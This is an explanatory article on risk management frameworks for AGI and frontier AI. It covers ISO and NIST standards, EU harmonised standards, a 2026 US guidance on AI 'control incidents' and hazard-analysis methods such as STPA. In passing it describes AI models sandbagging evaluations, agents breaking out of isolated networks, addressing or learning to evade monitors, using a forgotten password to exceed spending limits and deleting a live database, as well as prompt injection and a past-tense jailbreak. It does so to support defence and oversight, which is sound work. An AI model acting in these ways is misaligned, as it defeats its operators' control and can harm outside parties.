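# Risk management frameworks for AGI: what they would need to contain

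## Risk management and why AGI is a hard case for it

Risk management is the practice of finding out what could go wrong, judging how likely and how bad it would be, reducing the risk to a level that the people in charge will accept, and checking that it stays there. Nuclear operators, airlines and makers of medical devices have practised it for decades. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level, and several companies are trying to build it. A risk management framework for AGI would set out the principles and process for managing its risks, and the roles of the developer and the society around it.

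### The cycle

*Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, is a general reference for managing risk, written for any organisation and any type of risk. Its publisher, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is a federation of national standards bodies. ISO is preparing a third edition, and a committee draft went to ballot on 7 January 2026. The comment period has since closed.

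The committee responsible also has a standard for youth and school trips, listed in the Japanese Standards Association's overview of its work (2025). A school trip illustrates the cycle well. Suppose a school wants to take thirty twelve-year-olds swimming in a lake.

The staff first set the scope, which is one afternoon at one beach with thirty pupils and four adults. They also set criteria in advance for how much risk is too much, for example that no single mistake by one adult may be enough to cause a child's death. Then they identify the hazards, or potential sources of harm, such as cold water, a steep drop ten metres out, and a pupil who cannot swim and is too embarrassed to admit it. In the analysis, they estimate how likely each hazard is to hurt someone and how badly. In the evaluation, they compare the results with the criteria and find the risk of sunburn acceptable but not the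 risk of drowning. ISO calls identification, analysis and evaluation together risk assessment.

The next step is treatment. The school hires a lifeguard, ropes off the shallow water and gives every pupil a swimming test in a pool the week before. The risk before these measures is the inherent risk, and the risk that remains after them is the residual risk. If the residual risk still fails the criteria, the staff repeat the process or cancel. ISO warns that a control, its word for any measure that maintains or changes a risk, may not have the effect people assume, so on the day the staff monitor by counting heads every ten minutes and watching the wind. Consultation continues throughout the cycle, because parents know which children panic in water and the warden knows about the drop. Somebody also records the near miss, and the staff use that record as the starting point for next year's plan.

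### Two definitions of risk

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, so a chance of unexpected profit is also a risk. Safety engineers use a narrower definition. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which tells the drafters of standards how to deal with safety, defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), ISO's counterpart for electrical technology, reproduces that wording from the 1999 edition in its vocabulary entry *risk* (2013). The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), covers the safety of people, property and the environment.

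The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. This treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people as equal to one certain death, since the expected number of deaths is one in both cases. Few people would consider the two equally acceptable, and the word "combination" also allows a rule that gives extra weight to catastrophes.

The choice of definition matters a good deal for an AI developer, though it hardly matters for the school, which has every reason to care about the children in its charge. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage to outsiders, and that courts would make the developer pay a tenth of it. Three more months of testing would remove the danger but cost the developer $5 million in lost sales. Society would gain from the delay because the expected damage is $10 million, but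 the developer would lose money because its expected liability is only $1 million.

A company that reasoned this way would still be consistent with ISO 31000, which treats lost sales and harm to strangers alike as effects on objectives. The company may make public safety one of its objectives, and ISO's definition of a stakeholder includes anyone a decision affects, but top management decides how much risk the organisation may take, and of what type. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with contributions from over 100 experts, describes the gap between a developer's costs and the harm to others as a market failure. Its example is AI-generated intimate imagery of people who never consented to it. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not included in the cost of developing the product. Competition makes the problem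 worse, because a developer that delays a release for more tests can lose customers to a less careful rival.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) accordingly keeps the steps of ISO 31000 and gives priority to Guide 51 for their content. It also leaves out risk treatments that do not reduce harm, such as transferring the risk to another party. Insurance, for example, protects the company's finances but does not make the people its model could injure any safer. The safety definition suits AGI better because nearly all the potential victims are outside the company.

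### AGI and frontier AI

Definitions of AGI vary, which matters for safety because a safeguard that holds a human-level system might be useless against one that outperforms people at everything. In *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021) found seven names in the journal literature for machine intelligence at human level and above, among them "strong AI" and "artificial superintelligence", and no agreed definition. They introduce AGI as something that researchers expect to exceed human intelligence in every aspect, but in their review they use the term for any non-human agent at human level or above.

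Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many different tasks, such as writing code, summarising a paper or operating a computer, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as recognising faces. Because the technology keeps improving, a frontier system may be ordinary two years later.

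No system is generally accepted as AGI, so nobody can yet observe how well a framework manages one. People can observe how developers and governments manage frontier AI. That experience bears on AGI because some of the companies building frontier systems want to build AGI, and because these systems already show, in milder form, most of the features that would make AGI hard to manage. But the evidence is indirect, since a framework might work on systems that its overseers can outthink and fail on the first one they cannot. Even for present systems, Bengio and colleagues find little evidence of how far current practices reduce risk in real use, partly because there is little incident reporting and monitoring.

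### Framework, standard, law

Discussions of AI risk use these words loosely, and the documents behind them differ in authorship and force.

| Document | Who writes it | What force it has | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management framework | An organisation that manages a risk, or a body that advises it | Whatever the adopter gives it | The AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, a US agency |
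| Standard | A standards body, by consensus | Voluntary, unless a law or contract calls for it | ISO 31000 |
| Law | A legislature | Binding on everyone in its scope | The EU's AI Act |
| Frontier safety framework | A developer, about its own most capable models | The developer's promise, which a law may reinforce | The documents of Anthropic and Meta |

A standard gets its authority from the process that produces it. When the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) adopted ISO 31000 for the United States, its *Risk Management* (2018) stated that approval required due process and substantial agreement among the parties with a direct and material stake. A frontier safety framework doesn't have to meet these conditions, because a company can write and revise one alone. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated their frameworks in 2025, and a few jurisdictions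 have begun to turn some of the practices in them into legal duties. A document called a standard may not be one in this sense. Anthropic's "ASL-3 Deployment Standard," for example, is part of the company's own rules and was not written by a standards body.

### Where AGI strains the method

The risk management cycle suits the school trip because of conditions the staff can take for granted. The trip has one purpose, and thousands of schools have made similar ones. The lake can't harm the pupils before they arrive, and its depth doesn't change during the afternoon.

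A general-purpose system has no single purpose to write down. Under Guide 51, analysts set the scope by stating the intended use, then add the misuses they can foresee. Ziosi and colleagues judge the methods for anticipating misuse to be immature for frontier AI, because what a model can do depends on how users prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other software surrounds it. They add that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Such a list would be hard to finish. For example, researchers have got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

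Risk analysis needs probabilities, and older industries get many of theirs from accident records. AGI has no such record, and frontier AI has only a short one. Bengio and colleagues write that the evidence on risks that may arise from future capabilities consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Testing before release doesn't fully fill this gap, because test results are poor predictors of behaviour in use. In one study cited by Bengio and colleagues, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as their more reliable counterparts on standard benchmarks. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because rules made early may be useless or harmful,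 but waiting for proof may mean acting after the damage is done.

Product safety checks usually happen just before a product goes on sale. AGI could cause harm earlier, and McLean and colleagues place the risks of failed containment and lost control in the development phase as well as after it. The leading companies already have internal systems more capable than anything they sell, so checks at the point of sale may not have reached the system that most needs checking.

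A model's risks can also change after its release. Developers now get much of their improvement from work on a model after its initial training and from letting it use more computing power while it answers. A model that was too weak to worry about in its first tests may therefore be considerably more capable a year later, even if its base model is unchanged. This also undermines rules that apply only above a certain amount of training computation. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), other people can alter the model and more easily remove its safeguards.

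The most unusual difficulty is that the system itself may undermine the safeguards. AI models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Safeguards may also fail together more often than expected. If two barriers each fail once in 100 times, and independently, both fail together once in 10,000. A capable system that searches for a route past both makes their failures correlated, so that estimate no longer applies. How far present systems have come in this direction is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence from before December 2025, judged that systems then lacked the capabilities for a real loss of control but were improving in relevant ones, such as autonomous operation. McLean and colleagues raise the further concern that an AGI that redesigns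 itself may make the original controls ineffective, though they treat the degree of self-improvement this requires as a hypothesis.

Finally, some of the harm might be permanent. Product regulators already treat permanence as part of severity. The *Risk Lexicon* from the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) describes a scale with four severity categories, which depend partly on whether and how far an injured person can recover. In the loss-of-control scenarios that Bengio and colleagues describe, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Published model weights pose the same problem on a smaller scale, because no developer can recall them. The risk management cycle improves by learning from failures, so it can't correct for a failure that allows no second attempt and has to prevent it on the first pass.

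### What the early literature feared

Most of these worries predate the AI systems now used as examples of them. In August 2020, McLean and colleagues searched three databases for peer-reviewed articles on the risks of AGI. They found 136 and, after removing duplicates, screening the rest and checking reference lists, included 16. Half were philosophical discussions, and only three described what the AGI would do. The reviewers considered this a serious weakness because most formal methods of risk assessment require a description of the task and the goal.

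The reviewers sorted the feared risks into six categories:

- an AGI that removes itself from the control of its owners or managers;
- an AGI that receives or develops unsafe goals;
- the development of an unsafe AGI, especially in a race to be first;
- an AGI with poor ethics, morals and values;
- inadequate management, meaning the shortcomings of existing risk processes and law;
- existential risks, meaning dangers to humanity as a whole.

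A risk manager could not work from this list as it stands. In ISO's vocabulary, unsafe goals are a source of risk, escape from control is an event, human extinction is a consequence, and inadequate management is a weakness in the controls, so one disaster could appear under four headings. Deliberate misuse by people is mentioned in the introduction but has no category of its own, while Bengio and colleagues now make it one of their three main groups. The search also left out conference papers, preprints and books, so the small number of articles may understate how much had been written, especially since computer scientists publish much of their work in conference proceedings.

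*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) has since collected 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks, though these cover AI of every kind. The 16 articles contained nothing on defence, and several of the same reviewers later studied it in *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, Baber and colleagues), which examines an imagined combat drone with AGI on board. The risks they found included poorly aligned goals and superintelligence, but also excessive control of the system and the enfeeblement of the people around it. The researchers had to imagine the drone because AGI does not yet exist, which makes its risks hard for anyone in the field to identify.

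Two of the 16 articles examined existing rules. In one of them, Bradley (2020) assessed ISO 31000 against a superintelligent system and found critical shortcomings in how it identifies risks and assesses their likelihood and consequence. These shortcomings left the process open to unanticipated risks. Bradley concluded that current risk management is incomplete for such systems. McLean and colleagues concluded that work to make the processes fit for AGI should start immediately, whether or not AGI existed.

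## Existing standards and how they have been adapted to AI

When Bradley assessed ISO 31000 in 2020, ISO had not yet published a version of it for AI. It has since done so, and other bodies have similarly adapted management standards and cybersecurity guidance. But an April 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues found that most AI-specific risk management standards predate frontier AI and address narrow systems. Although the stages of the risk management cycle apply fairly well to frontier AI, the guidance within each stage is a poor fit because it is usually written for systems with a stated purpose, an identifiable owner and a track record.

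### ISO/IEC 23894: the general process applied to AI

ISO 31000 sets out the stages of a risk management process and leaves each organisation to supply the content. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) keeps those stages and adds guidance on AI.

ISO/IEC 23894 has an annex of risk sources typical of AI, such as a complex environment, hardware problems, lack of transparency, and technology that isn't ready for the intended job. If a hospital wants to buy software that looks for tumours in chest X-rays, its risk manager can work through this annex, and might ask whether the software has ever processed images from the hospital's old scanner. With ISO 31000 alone, she would have to identify the hazards herself. She should also look at incident reports on similar systems and interview experts. She has to allow for the failure of controls too, such as a radiologist who checks every result but is tired by late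 afternoon.

She would get much less help with a frontier model that can write code, browse the web and send email. Ziosi and colleagues list further risk sources that matter for such a model, including its capabilities (for example, skill at breaking into computers), its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its tools and permissions allow it to do). Incident reports are also a weaker guide. Public databases of AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent events that attracted attention, and they can't contain an event that has never happened.

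In existing frameworks, an organisation sets its scope and objectives early and refines them later. A hospital assessing software can do this because it knows what the software is for. But the developer of a frontier model may learn what the model can do only during the risk analysis, so Ziosi and colleagues question when a developer can reasonably be confident that it knows enough to set objectives.

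### ISO/IEC 42001: certifying the organisation

ISO has long published standards for management systems, such as ISO 9001 for quality. They require an organisation to write down its policies and objectives, assign responsibilities, audit its own work and correct what went wrong. An outside body can then certify that the organisation meets the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) applies this model to AI.

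Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company that makes the X-ray software would first determine its role, such as a producer that develops AI, a provider that offers an AI product or service, or a customer that uses one. It would then set objectives, which in the standard range from accountability and transparency to having enough AI expertise on the staff. Next, it would assess and treat its risks, consider the effects on individuals and society, and keep records that an auditor can examine. The main gain over ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, which contain only guidance, is that ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements an outsider can check.

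The certificate applies to the organisation, though, and isn't evidence that a particular model is safe. A developer could in principle follow its procedures, accept a large risk under criteria it chose itself, and stay certified.

Frontier AI also blurs the roles the standard relies on. Google and Microsoft are both producers and providers, and a customer that retrains a model on its own data begins to resemble a producer. If a start-up retrains a large developer's model, connects it to a third company's payment tool and sells the result to a bank, each of the four could draw a sensible boundary around its own part while nobody examines how the model and the payment tool interact. Ziosi and colleagues find no standardised way to list such dependencies or to say who is responsible for each one, although some agencies have proposed an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of a system's components.

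### European harmonised standards

The European Union needs standards that providers can use to show they comply with its AI Act. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a risk management process covering health, safety and fundamental rights. The X-ray software would be high-risk because it is a medical device. If the provider follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, authorities will presume that the provider meets the duty the standard covers. This presumption applies only once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

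The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a risk management standard for this purpose (draft prEN 18228) and a separate quality management standard (draft prEN 18286). They couldn't adopt ISO/IEC 23894 unchanged because it uses ISO's broad definition of risk, which isn't limited to harm. In October 2025, the quality management draft became the first of the set to reach public enquiry, the round of outside comment before approval.

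These standards suit a product with a specific use, such as X-ray software, better than they suit the general-purpose model that might be inside it. The EU AI Act classifies systems by use, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that general-purpose systems don't fit neatly into one category and that companies may game the definitions to reduce their obligations. The EU has a separate Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

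### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

In the United States, the main general document is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, is not a regulator, so use of the framework is voluntary. NIST adapted the definition of risk from ISO 31000 and took the layout from its own cybersecurity framework. The AI framework has four broad functions, which divide into categories and then into specific outcomes.

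- **Govern** covers the policies, responsibilities and culture that the other functions depend on. The hospital decides who answers for the X-ray software and who can withdraw it.
- **Map** establishes the context. Staff write down why they want the software, who will use it, and whom it could affect, from single patients to whole communities.
- **Measure** covers testing and tracking. Staff find out how many tumours the software misses, and whether it misses more in some groups of patients than in others.
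- **Manage** covers the decision and its consequences. The hospital decides whether to go ahead, deals with the most serious risks first and prepares for failures.

Frontier AI causes the most difficulty in the Map function of NIST's framework, because the later steps depend on the context of use, which the developer of a general-purpose model can only partly describe. The Manage function also has a gap. NIST advises organisations to safely stop development and deployment when catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks, but it doesn't prescribe how much risk is tolerable or explain how to tell when a catastrophic risk is present. Two developers could therefore follow the framework with equal care and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

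NIST intended the framework to be adapted to particular sectors and technologies through profiles. Its Generative AI Profile (2024) covers models that produce text, images and other content. It lists twelve risks, including confident false statements and help with chemical or biological weapons, and suggests about 200 actions to address them. Ziosi and colleagues note that it treats human behaviour, including misuse and the unsafe repurposing of a model, as an important source of risk. It also relies heavily on evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Ziosi and colleagues find little guidance on how to estimate risk from the results. For example, an evaluation can show that a model correctly answers questions about a dangerous virus, but not how likely anyone is to cause an outbreak with those answers.

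Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a more demanding profile for developers of general-purpose AI and revised it in 2025. They kept NIST's four functions and added practices for large models. Under the profile, developers should, for instance, set thresholds for unacceptable risk and explicitly decide whether to proceed before each major stage of development or deployment. They should also do the assessments that only they have the information to do, since a company that rents access to a model can't inspect its training. Of the adaptations discussed so far, this one applies most directly to frontier AI, but it lacks the authority of a federal agency and didn't go through a standards body's consensus process.

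In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. This would narrow the list of harms that organisations consider, without closing the gaps in Map and Manage. Both profiles build on the 2023 text.

### The Cyber AI Profile: AI as something to defend

NIST is adapting its mature cybersecurity guidance to AI. Its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 lists the security outcomes an organisation should achieve, under the functions Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. On 16 December 2025 NIST released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies those outcomes to AI, and took comments until 30 January 2026. The draft sets out AI-specific considerations for each group of outcomes and, according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*,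 gives each item a priority level from 1 to 3 to help organisations plan.

NIST groups the considerations into three areas, called Secure, Defend and Thwart. Under Secure, an insurance company would protect its claims-processing model against tampering. Under Defend, it might use AI to sort through thousands of security alerts. Under Thwart, it would train its staff to handle calls in which someone uses a clone of the chief executive's voice to request a transfer. Some of the advice goes beyond conventional computer security. For example, Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) notes that, under the Govern function, teams should know which business results depend on AI and be able to respond when it makes a mistake.

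NIST wrote the profile for organisations that adopt AI and deliberately kept the term "AI systems" broad. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says it covers recommendation engines as well as large language models and agents. That breadth is more useful to an insurer with a dozen different tools than to a frontier developer, whose main concern may be a single model far more capable than the rest. The profile's three areas cover AI as something that people attack, use for defence or use as a weapon, and none is built around an AI agent that breaks its own operator's limits without being told to.

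### When the system is the source of the incident

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

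The term "super intelligence" in the title comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, described in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order told federal agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence" in their communications and policy documents. It defines SI as covering the same technologies that US law already calls AI, so the agencies' use of the term doesn't mean they think machines have surpassed people. An "SI agent" in the practices is an AI agent, meaning a model with software that lets it use tools and take actions towards a goal.

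The agencies drew on SP 800-61, NIST's guide to handling cybersecurity incidents. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces the guide's history back to a 1991 publication. The current, third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), makes incident response part of an organisation's whole cybersecurity strategy. The guide depends on a definition in US law that treats the system as the target. Under this definition, an incident is mainly an event that jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system.

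NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set to define the task or keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

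Suppose a developer asks an agent to find security flaws in a practice server on an isolated network, but the agent finds a gap in the isolation, reaches the internet and copies files from a hospital. This is a cybersecurity incident for the hospital and a control incident for the developer. If the developer's staff had closed the gap just before the agent used it, it would have been a near-miss. If a stranger had planted text on a web page telling the agent to take the files, an attack known as prompt injection, the hospital would lose the same files, but the agencies would count the action as instructed and would not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. A control incident can also occur without a cybersecurity incident, such as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment with its operator's money.

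When a company responds to an ordinary intrusion, it can usually trust its own tools. That is less safe to assume in a control incident, because the intruder is an AI system that the company built and equipped with tools, and the company may be running hundreds of copies of it. The agencies therefore adapted each stage of incident response.

To prepare, developers should assume that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They should give each agent only the access its task requires, limit communication between agents, and send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. They should pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved. According to the National Law Review's summary of the practices, developers should also assess the risk before a training run or test, and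 start only when their leadership is satisfied with it.

Under **Detect**, developers should watch the model's reasoning and outputs as well as the machines and the network, and keep their logs where agents can't alter them. Many monitors are AI models that read what an agent writes, so an agent could in principle address the monitor directly. The agencies therefore advise treating an agent's outputs as possible attacks on the monitor.

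**Respond.** Automatic systems should shut down the affected agent and pause similar ones, partly for speed. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk. Investigators should check whether similar agents were involved or had the same control failure. They should have humans verify the key facts, and should cross-check those facts with models from outside the family that caused the incident.

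**Recover.** Before restarting, the developer should rebuild from versions known to be clean and confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. An incident during training needs extra care, because penalising an agent only when a monitor catches it misbehaving may teach it to avoid the monitor. The agencies advise recovering in a way that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect.

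Developers should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, including systems it only used to reach others. After making legally required reports, they should voluntarily share information on control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA, and explain why the agent acted as it did.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, criticises the practices. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and writes that about half reached an outside party. None of the outsiders was training or testing an agent at the time, so the guidance was not addressed to them. This criticism is partly fair. The hospital in the example would hear from the developer if it followed the practices, but hospital staff would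 find little guidance on how to notice or investigate the intrusion themselves.

He also points out that the monitoring practices leave out identity records, such as the access tokens an agent uses to log in to other people's systems. The omission matters because those systems usually keep their own record of the login, which would be harder for the agent to alter. He objects to the treatment of prompt injection partly because responders have to act before they know whether anyone instructed the agent, which may become clear only after an investigation. A developer would be wise to begin with the same steps in either case and classify the incident afterwards.

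NIST plans to extend its main guide, SP 800-61. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the May workshop, and MeriTalk describes the plans in that report. The updated guide would have a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST has set no deadlines. The practices may gain some force even without a law, since lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably.

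### The documents side by side

An organisation can use several of these documents at once. The table shows roughly which stages of the risk management cycle each one addresses. ISO/IEC 23894 has no column because it uses the stages listed in the left column. The cybersecurity documents fit these stages less closely because their own stages largely follow the course of an incident.

| Stage of the cycle | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI framework | Cyber AI Profile | October 2026 practices |
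|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and criteria | Role, policy, objectives | Govern, Map | Govern | Prepare: task limits, severity scores |
| Identification | Risk assessment | Map | Identify | Prepare: possible escape routes |
| Analysis and evaluation | Risk and impact assessment | Measure, Manage | Identify | Prepare: assessment before a run |
| Treatment | Risk treatment, controls | Manage | Protect, Respond, Recover | Prepare, Respond, Recover |
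| Monitoring and review | Audits, correction | Measure, Manage | Detect, Identify | Detect, Recover |
| Consultation and reporting | Communication, records | Govern, Map | Govern, Respond | Report |

Every column has an entry for criteria, but none of the documents contains a limit on acceptable risk. An organisation certified under ISO/IEC 42001 chooses its own criteria, and a developer that follows the October practices starts a run when its own leadership is satisfied. This is reasonable for a standard that has to serve hospitals, insurers and banks, but for frontier AI it leaves the most important decision, how much risk to accept, to the company that has the most to gain from going ahead.

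### Three types of open problem

Ziosi and colleagues sort the unsolved problems of frontier AI risk management into three types, since different problems call for different kinds of work.

The first type is shortcomings in implementation, where people broadly agree on what to do and established methods allow it, but organisations don't do it well. For example, risk managers know that a model's risk depends partly on what it is connected to and where it is used. A model that can only answer questions is less dangerous than the same model with access to a company's email and bank account. Yet Ziosi and colleagues find that many developers' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities, and look less systematically at tools, permissions and the setting in which people use the model.

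Some frontier AI practices depart from established risk management methods or are hard to fit within them. Safety engineers in industries such as aviation express the limit of acceptable risk as a probability of harm of a given severity. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger specified safeguards. These thresholds may be easier to test, but they reflect only part of the risk. For example, if a new criminal group starts looking for help with an attack, the risk rises even though the model's test score stays the same.

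The remaining type is a lack of scientific or technical consensus, for example about how effective safeguards are. Engineers in older industries know from experience how often a standard control, such as a pressure valve, fails. Many controls for frontier AI are recent, and some have no sustained record of use in real conditions. A developer can list "the model refuses dangerous requests" as a control, but nobody can yet estimate its failure rate with the same confidence.

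Their review lists ten open problems for the planning stage, where an organisation sets its scope, objectives and criteria. They class five as shortcomings in implementation, five as misalignment with established methods, and none as a lack of scientific consensus. The first problem they link to scientific disagreement comes at the next stage and concerns how well controls work. Developers and standards bodies could therefore start on the planning problems before researchers agree on how to measure safeguards.

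## Finding the risks and modelling how harm would happen

Frontier developers have mostly relied on expert judgement to identify risks. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting, but described no systematic method. A developer working this way may well find the main dangers but can't easily tell whether it has missed one.

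To find risks, developers can search published catalogues, let testers explore a model freely, or analyse the model and the people and machines around it as one system. An invented example shows what each method finds. A company that sells weather forecasts uses an AI agent to improve its forecasting software. The agent can read and change the company's code, rent computers through its cloud account and search the web. An engineer approves the agent's code changes and sets a weekly spending limit. An automatic monitor reads the agent's activity logs, and a separate platform team can suspend its cloud access.

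### Working from catalogues

The easiest way to start is to read what other people have already found. The AI risk repository of Slattery and colleagues is the largest collection of identified risks. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue that engineers can use as a checklist. It follows a general-purpose model from its training data to its deployment, and lists both the sources of risk and measures against the risks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) instead groups risks by their effects, into misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophe.

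With these lists, the weather company would soon ask whether text planted on a web page could redirect its agent, and whether the agent could make destructive mistakes. In July 2025, according to the World Internet Conference, an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database even though the user had asked it to pause code changes. The platform then separated its development databases from the live ones, and the weather company could do the same before it starts. Under social and structural risks, the company might also ask what would happen to the junior researchers whose work the agent takes over.

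A catalogue can't contain a risk that nobody has thought of, and Gipiškis and colleagues warn readers not to treat theirs as exhaustive. Its entries are also general. The entry "excessive access", for example, is worth checking, but it doesn't identify which forgotten password in which file gives the agent too much access.

### Open-ended red teaming

In red teaming, testers try to make a system fail or cause harm. They often work through set categories, such as help with biological weapons, but open-ended red teaming removes that restriction. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends that both developers' staff and outside testers do open-ended red teaming, with enough expertise, time and access to the model. It also recommends that developers commit not to interfere with or suppress the outside testers' findings.

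Analysts might discover, for example, that a model can take in very long texts. A user could then give it many papers containing knowledge it didn't acquire in training. If the analysts had assumed that the model could help with a biological weapon only through knowledge from its training, they would have to revise their assessment.

Suppose the weather company's testers set a task that needs more computing power than the spending limit allows. The agent searches old versions of the code, finds a password that a former employee left there three years ago, and rents 50 machines on another team's account. The company probably wouldn't have found this risk by reading a catalogue.

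A red-teaming result is harder to interpret when it shows no problems. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that red teaming establishes only a lower bound on what a system can do, since a failed attempt to produce a behaviour doesn't prove that the system is incapable of it. Testers also usually attack the agent, and are unlikely to examine the staff rota that determines who answers an alarm at night or on a weekend.

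### Analysing the whole system with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control, which can occur even when no part has broken. Engineers use it in aviation, rail and the car industry. Mylius applied STPA's four stages to an AI agent doing research inside an AI company.

1. **Losses and hazards.** Analysts list the outcomes that stakeholders can't accept, then the system states that would lead to them under worst-case conditions. STPA calls these states hazards, a narrower use of the word than usual. For the weather company, a loss would be the exposure of customers' data, and a hazard would be an agent that can reach both that data and the open web. Inverting the hazard gives a safety constraint: the agent must never have both kinds of access at once.
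2. **Control structure.** They draw a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system, and what feedback comes back. A controller may be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each instruction in the diagram, they ask whether harm could follow if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it in the wrong form or situation, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or too short a time.
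4. **Loss scenarios.** They work out why each unsafe action might happen. The cause may be a fault, missing feedback, a conflict of goals, or a controller's mistaken picture of the system.

The instruction to suspend the agent's cloud access could contribute to harm in four ways. The platform team might never give it, even though the agent is using another team's account. The team might give it while the agent is moving the forecast archive, and leave half the files missing. The team might give it the next morning, after the data has gone. Or the suspension might expire after an hour, before anyone has found the cause.

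The last stage identifies the reasons. The platform team sees cloud spending only in a daily report, so 50 new machines can run all night unnoticed. The monitor sends its alerts to the engineer, who assumes that the platform team receives them too. Suspending access stops the agent from renting more machines but leaves the rented ones running, with whatever programs the agent put on them. Every part works as designed, and Mylius counts the ability to find such cases among the method's main advantages over techniques that look for broken components.

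| Hazard in the example | Catalogue | Open-ended red teaming | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted web text redirects the agent | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the diagram includes web pages |
| The agent deletes live data | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| The agent uses a forgotten password | Only in general terms | Yes | Only if someone knows the password exists |
| Rented machines keep running after suspension | Unlikely | Perhaps | Yes |
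| Two teams each expect the other to respond | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes |
| The trade stops training junior researchers | Yes | No | Only if analysts list it as a loss |

STPA depends on an accurate diagram, so it can miss the password that the testers found by accident. A company would do best to use all three methods and add what the testers find to the diagram.

There is little evidence so far on how well STPA works for frontier AI. Mylius worked through one published scenario on paper, does not claim that only STPA could have found the same causes, and recommends a trial on a real system. STPA may take less effort than developers fear. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in ordinary software services, and Google judged that the same analysis done at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. STPA doesn't estimate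 how likely a scenario is, so a developer with forty scenarios and time to fix ten needs another way to choose among them.

### Event trees and fault trees

Risk modelling breaks the path from a hazard to a harm into steps whose probability and severity people can estimate. Much of the method comes from nuclear power. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex system.

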